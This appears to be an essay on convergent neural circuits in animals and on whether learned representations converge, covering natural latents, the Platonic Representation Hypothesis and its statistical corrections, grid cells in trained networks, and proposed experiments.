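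A closer match for the vertical lobe is the mushroom body, the part of an insect's brain that learns about smells, where signals also spread out and converge again. The two circuits look the same in a simplified diagram but seem to compute different things. In a fruit fly, each middle neuron takes input from about seven sources and responds only when several are active together. About 50 types of source allow about 100 million different sets of seven, so even similar smells activate different middle neurons, and the fly can learn about each smell separately. Each tiny neuron in the vertical lobe has only one input, so it can't detect a combination on its own. Together, these neurons may instead give the octopus many separately adjustable copies of each signal.

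### Whether the runs were separate

Even these circuits may not have separate origins. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* (2022) finds that cells of the vertical lobe use genes in a similar way to the middle neurons of the fly's mushroom body, and notes that other researchers have suggested a common origin for mushroom-body-like structures in distantly related invertebrates. If so, the shared layout would be partly inherited, as *Pax6* is for eyes. All of these animals certainly inherited neurons, synapses and most of the chemicals that neurons use to signal. Long-term potentiation could be a common result of using those parts, in which case finding it in all of these animals wouldn't show that a brain built of something else would need it too.

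The table gives a rough judgement of how separate each pair is.

| Similar trait | Animals | What they inherited from a common ancestor | Separate origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place cells | Titmice and rats | The hippocampus and many of its cell types | Probably one |
| Sensory circuits | Birds and mammals | Inhibitory neurons, the thalamus, perhaps the circuit | One or two |
| Number neurons in the front-line decision areas | Crows and monkeys | Perhaps a rough sense of number | Probably two |
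| Spreading and converging circuits | Octopuses and flies | Neurons and genes, perhaps a simple version of the circuit | One or two |
| Camera eyes | Octopuses and people | Light-sensitive cells, opsins and *Pax6* | Two for the lens and retina |

The number of apparent convergences also depends on how precisely the circuits are described. "Signals spread out and converge" fits the vertical lobe, the mushroom body and the cerebellum, but it could fit so many other circuits that a match is less surprising. More precise descriptions, such as the number of inputs per neuron or the site of potentiation, give fewer matches. Selective reporting may also inflate the count. A paper that finds number neurons in crows is likely to attract more attention than one that finds none, and nobody knows how many negative results have gone unpublished.

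Hearing provides a fairer test because researchers have directly compared how birds and mammals locate sounds. Both rely partly on the tiny difference in when a sound reaches each ear. A barn owl has rows of neurons, each tuned to a different time difference, so the position of the most active neuron shows where the sound came from. Gerbils and guinea pigs instead seem to compare the overall activity of two broadly tuned groups of neurons, one on each side of the brain.

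In 2004 Nicol Harper and David McAlpine calculated which method would be more accurate for a given head size and pitch of sound. The two broad groups work best for a small head and low sounds, as in gerbils, and the row of neurons for the higher sounds that owls use. If they are right, owls and gerbils use different methods because they face different problems, which would support the idea that the problem shapes the solution. Christine Köppl and Catherine Carr tested this explanation in 2008 on chickens, which have small heads and hear low sounds like gerbils but are more closely related to owls. At most of the pitches they tested, the chickens had rows of tuned neurons like an owl's.

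## Should selection make learned abstractions converge?

Chickens and gerbils seem to face the same problem in locating sounds but solve it differently. This is a reason for caution about the broader claim that selection should lead learners in the same world to share abstractions.

### What the claim depends on

Selection could plausibly make learned abstractions converge if the learners share an environment, need to predict similar things about it, are penalized for complexity, and face a problem with few compact solutions.

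A frog and a bee in the same meadow need to predict different things. The frog has to predict where a small moving object will be in a moment, and the bee has to predict which flowers will have nectar. Without a penalty on complexity, a learner could store everything it observed and would never need a concept.

The number of compact solutions to a task is the hardest thing to check. To walk straight home, an ant could track how far east and north of the nest it is, or its distance and direction from the nest. Both methods take two numbers, and either pair can be calculated from the other, so two ants using different methods have the same information in different forms. Convergence can therefore mean that one learner's abstractions translate into another's or, more strongly, that both learners use the same form.

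### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows when translation is guaranteed. Two Bayesian learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different latents, hidden variables such as the temperature of a gas. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent determines the value of hers, whichever latent he uses.

Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

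mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that, given Λ, neither part helps predict the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 flips of one coin, whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. If the first batch has 700 heads, the second will probably have about 700 too. But someone who already knows that the bias is 0.7 can't use the first batch to predict the second any better, so the bias satisfies mediation. The bias can also be estimated from either batch alone, usually to within 0.03. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent. The temperature of a gas is another, because any small region of the gas gives nearly the same reading and distant regions have little else in common.

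The main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. Suppose Bob's latent Λ satisfies mediation and Alice's latent Λ′ satisfies redundancy. The two parts X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Λ′, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies, so Λ′ has only one possible value once Λ is fixed.

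The theorem allows for some error. For example, Wentworth and Lorell calculate that seeing the second batch of flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether most flips in the first batch were heads, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. If each batch were a single flip, seeing the second would leave 0.92 bits and the guarantee would be 1.84 bits, which is useless because a yes-or-no question has at most 1 bit of uncertainty.

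Bob's latent might be the bias, or the bias plus the year on the coin. It could even be a full record of either batch, because someone who has that record learns nothing more from that batch. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from each batch alone, which is the redundancy condition, so only natural latents give her the guarantee.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, which the frog and the bee don't. It also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the observations into the same parts, that Bob's latent explains everything that links those parts, and that a useful natural latent exists, which it often doesn't.

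Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that translation is possible. If Bob stores all 1,000 flips, he could calculate the bias from them but might never do so. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition, but no proof, that real learners with limited capacity between observing and predicting would tend to use a natural latent, because it is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation.

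The genomic bottleneck limits what an animal inherits rather than what passes through its brain, so the argument carries over better if X₁ is the surroundings of past generations and X₂ those of the next. The genome is then the narrow channel between them, and the best thing for it to carry is whatever stays the same, such as the sweetness of ripe fruit. Wentworth and Lorell give an example with this structure, though they do not apply it to genomes. In their example, one component of a system persists over a long time while the rest becomes unpredictable, and the persistent component is the natural latent.

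### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the paper's analogy, images and text are shadows of one world, and better models recover more of that world.

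Their measure of similarity compares neighbours. For each item i, they list the k items that model A represents as most similar to it, N_A(i), and do the same for model B:

score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. Models that did well on a wide range of other tasks had similar representations, while weak models differed more from one another.

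Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely. The highest scores were only about 0.16, however, meaning that the two models shared an average of one or two of each item's 10 nearest neighbours. Chance would give a score of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is a strong match obscured by noise or a weak match.

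Their explanations resemble the conditions above. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broad training narrows the choice. Deep networks also tend to learn simple solutions. A large model can compute more functions, so the best one is more likely to be within its reach, while small models may learn different substitutes.

This last explanation is a problem for the idea that the genomic bottleneck causes convergence. If small models settle on different solutions because they can't reach the best one, lineages with small genomes might do the same. A large brain grown from a small genome would avoid this only if the best solution has a short description.

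### Correcting the measurements

Larger models can also look more alike for purely statistical reasons, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows. Some measures, including CKA, give unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the number of units relative to the number of test items. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their best match is more likely to be high by chance.

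To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, then repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. With c as the score that only 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

(observed score − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if this is negative

Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.30 where c is 0.20, and a large pair scores 0.50 where c is 0.43. Both corrected scores are about 0.12, although the large pair's raw score makes it look much better aligned.

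Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction greatly weakened the trend in measures that use all the distances between items. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian view and describe it as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

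*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the neighbour measure differs from CKA in two ways: it looks at small groups instead of the whole set, and it ignores distances. To separate the effects of these differences, the paper introduces a measure that covers the whole set but also ignores distances. For each model, it joins all the items into one network using the links with the shortest total length, then counts the links that two models' networks share. This measure also rose with model size after correction, and its correlation with the neighbour measure was 0.968.

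However, such a network always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half the links are as local as possible. The high correlation is therefore less surprising than it looks, and is weaker evidence of agreement over the whole set.

You et al. then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between the two models. The table shows how much of the original score remained.

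| Strictness | Credit for a link 10% longer in one model | Neighbour measure | Whole-set measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | 91% | 86% | 83% |
| Stricter | 39% | 39% | 35% |
| Strict | under 0.01% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The stricter rules only remove credit, so the scores had to fall. The flatter trend with model size is more informative. Still, the tolerant row suggests that shared links typically differ in length by about 15%, which may be close enough for many purposes.

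The number of test items matters even more. Earlier work measured the match between models of different kinds of data on about 1,000 items. According to the abstract of *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), the match drops substantially with millions of items, and what remains reflects broad categories of meaning. This is plausible because, among 1,000 pictures, a dog's nearest neighbours may be the only other dogs, so two models can agree just by recognising dogs. Among millions, they would have to agree on which dogs are most alike, and captions rarely include enough detail to determine that.

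### What networks share with brains

Vision networks also share other features with one another, some of which appear in animals. Chen and Bonner found that a few dimensions common to many networks account for most of a network's similarity to the human brain. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) separates dimensions that recur across networks from those specific to one. The recurring dimensions predicted people's similarity judgements well, as well as activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area that responds to objects. Macaques don't read captions or look at photographs from the internet, so neither can explain why their neurons match these dimensions.

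*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) aligned the brain responses of different people and found that they share many dimensions. The responses vary little along most of these dimensions, which makes them easy to miss. But people also share their species' genes, so their agreement can't show how much of this shared structure comes from the world alone.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a test from the Platonic hypothesis. If brains also approximate the shared model of reality, then models that are larger, or trained on more kinds of task or several kinds of data, should match brain activity better. In Raugel's experiments, a fiftyfold increase in model size improved the match only slightly. A positive result would also be ambiguous, because larger models are usually trained on more data.

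Representations that match in structure may still differ in meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small dark pellets that move like flies. The cells that trigger the snap would fire the same way whether they stood for "fly" or for "fly or pellet". Similarly, two networks that group the same pictures together might be responding to cats, or to the sofas people photograph them on. The paper suggests studying how a system uses its representations in a task, not just how they are arranged.

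### Grid cells

Grid cells seemed to be the most striking case of a network rediscovering something in the brain. These neurons sit next to the hippocampus, and each one fires when an animal is at any of many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Neuroscientists think they help with path integration, or working out one's position by adding up one's own movements, as the ant does. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) reported that networks trained to keep track of their location developed units with grid-like activity, which suggested that grids arise from the demands of the task itself.

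Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, trained such networks under a wide range of settings. The networks almost always learned to path integrate but almost never learned grids. Grids appeared when the networks had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells instead of reporting position directly, and the place cells needed a finely tuned profile. The resulting units also lacked key properties of real grid cells. Researchers who already knew about grid cells could find settings that produced them, but knowing the task was not enough to predict them.

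Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

Other researchers have obtained grids from more general requirements. In *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022), the code for position must change consistently with each movement and keep different places distinct. Firing rates also can't be negative, and activity uses energy. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) requires the network's activity to change in proportion to the distance travelled. Schaeffer's group has also produced grids without place-cell targets.

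So path integration has many solutions, and grids stand out only after further constraints, including a limit on energy use, rule out most of the others. The energy limit is reasonable, since animals have limited energy. But these researchers, too, knew which pattern they were looking for when they chose their requirements.

### Other reasons for networks to agree

Networks may agree because they learned from the same data, since many large models train on overlapping collections from the internet. A forum post, *Exploring the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tried to test this by comparing image classifiers on pictures unlike those in their training set, and found that they still agreed. But the post changed only the test pictures, so shared training data could still explain the agreement.

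Models of chemistry give a better idea of how much data matters. Envisioning's *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes a study of nearly sixty scientific models. Their representations were similar for inputs like their training data, but most collapsed for very different inputs. The models seem to share a summary of the training data more than a model of reality. Still, such models don't learn by imitating human prose, so their representations can agree without it.

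Raugel's results with satellite and microscope pictures also suggest that shared scenes aren't the whole explanation.

The test items can also create agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the input as well as the model. Even untrained networks may place two nearly identical pictures close together. Shuffling captions doesn't remove this effect, because the captions reflect some of the real similarities among the pictures.

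Shared architecture seems a weaker explanation, since the 78 vision models included different designs, and architecture had little effect on odd-one-out choices. But all these models consist of layers of simple units and learn by gradient descent. Macaques are a useful comparison partly because they don't learn by gradient descent.

Imitation of people probably explains much of the match between vision models and language models. People sort what they see into categories and write about them, so a language model trained on their text learns categories that come partly from human vision. A vision model trained without labels doesn't copy text, but people chose what to photograph and usually put one object in the middle. The two models could therefore agree because both learned from data that people produced.

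### Where to expect divergence

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so a learner with only touch and a learner with only sight can't reach identical representations. *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* reports that no linear transformation aligns the visual and verbal representations it tested, and argues that larger models won't fix this because pictures and words contain different information. This counts against the view that sufficiently capable models must become equivalent whatever data they learn from, but it leaves open whether they represent the information common to both kinds of data in the same way.

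A system's body and goals also affect whether its abstractions converge with those of other systems. Huh and colleagues note that robotics, unlike vision and language, has no standard representation yet. One reason may be that a gripper and a four-legged walker need different information about the same rock. A change of goal can also make a network less similar to others. CLIP, which was trained with captions, matched language models' representations more closely than other vision models did, but the match weakened after further training to classify ImageNet photographs.

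We should therefore expect learners with the same sense to share low-level features more than task-specific ones. Edges and colours are useful for nearly everything an animal does with its eyes. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another, with a small trained layer in between. The early layers were more interchangeable than the late ones. This fits Shuvaev's transfer results and the similarity of early visual neurons across species.

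The prediction doesn't extend to learners with different senses. A language model has no edges to detect, but it shares broad categories like "dog" with a vision model.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test the theory of natural latents directly in a simulated world, because they would know every hidden cause. They could give one network only light and another only touch, and train both to predict what happens next. The theory predicts that the networks could translate each other's representations of shape but not of colour. Penalising activity in some runs would show whether the penalty leads the networks to use the same form, or only forms that can be translated into each other.

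Researchers could use the same world to test the role of human language by writing captions for its scenes in two invented languages, one that names objects by kind and one that groups them by weight. If a vision network matched a language model much better when the captions named objects by kind, then much of the match between today's models would come from the categories people write about. To separate the effects of data and architecture, researchers could train several designs on photographs taken by people and on footage from cameras that nobody aims, then measure the agreement using millions of test items and the correction for chance.

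To test whether a genomic bottleneck causes convergence, researchers would need separately evolved populations. They could start many populations from different random genomes in the same world and vary only genome size, with mutation and selection but no copying of learned weights. They could then compare the networks after each had learned for a lifetime. Populations with small genomes should end up more alike than those with large ones if a tight bottleneck causes convergence, and less alike if small genomes leave each lineage with a different makeshift solution, as the capacity argument implies.
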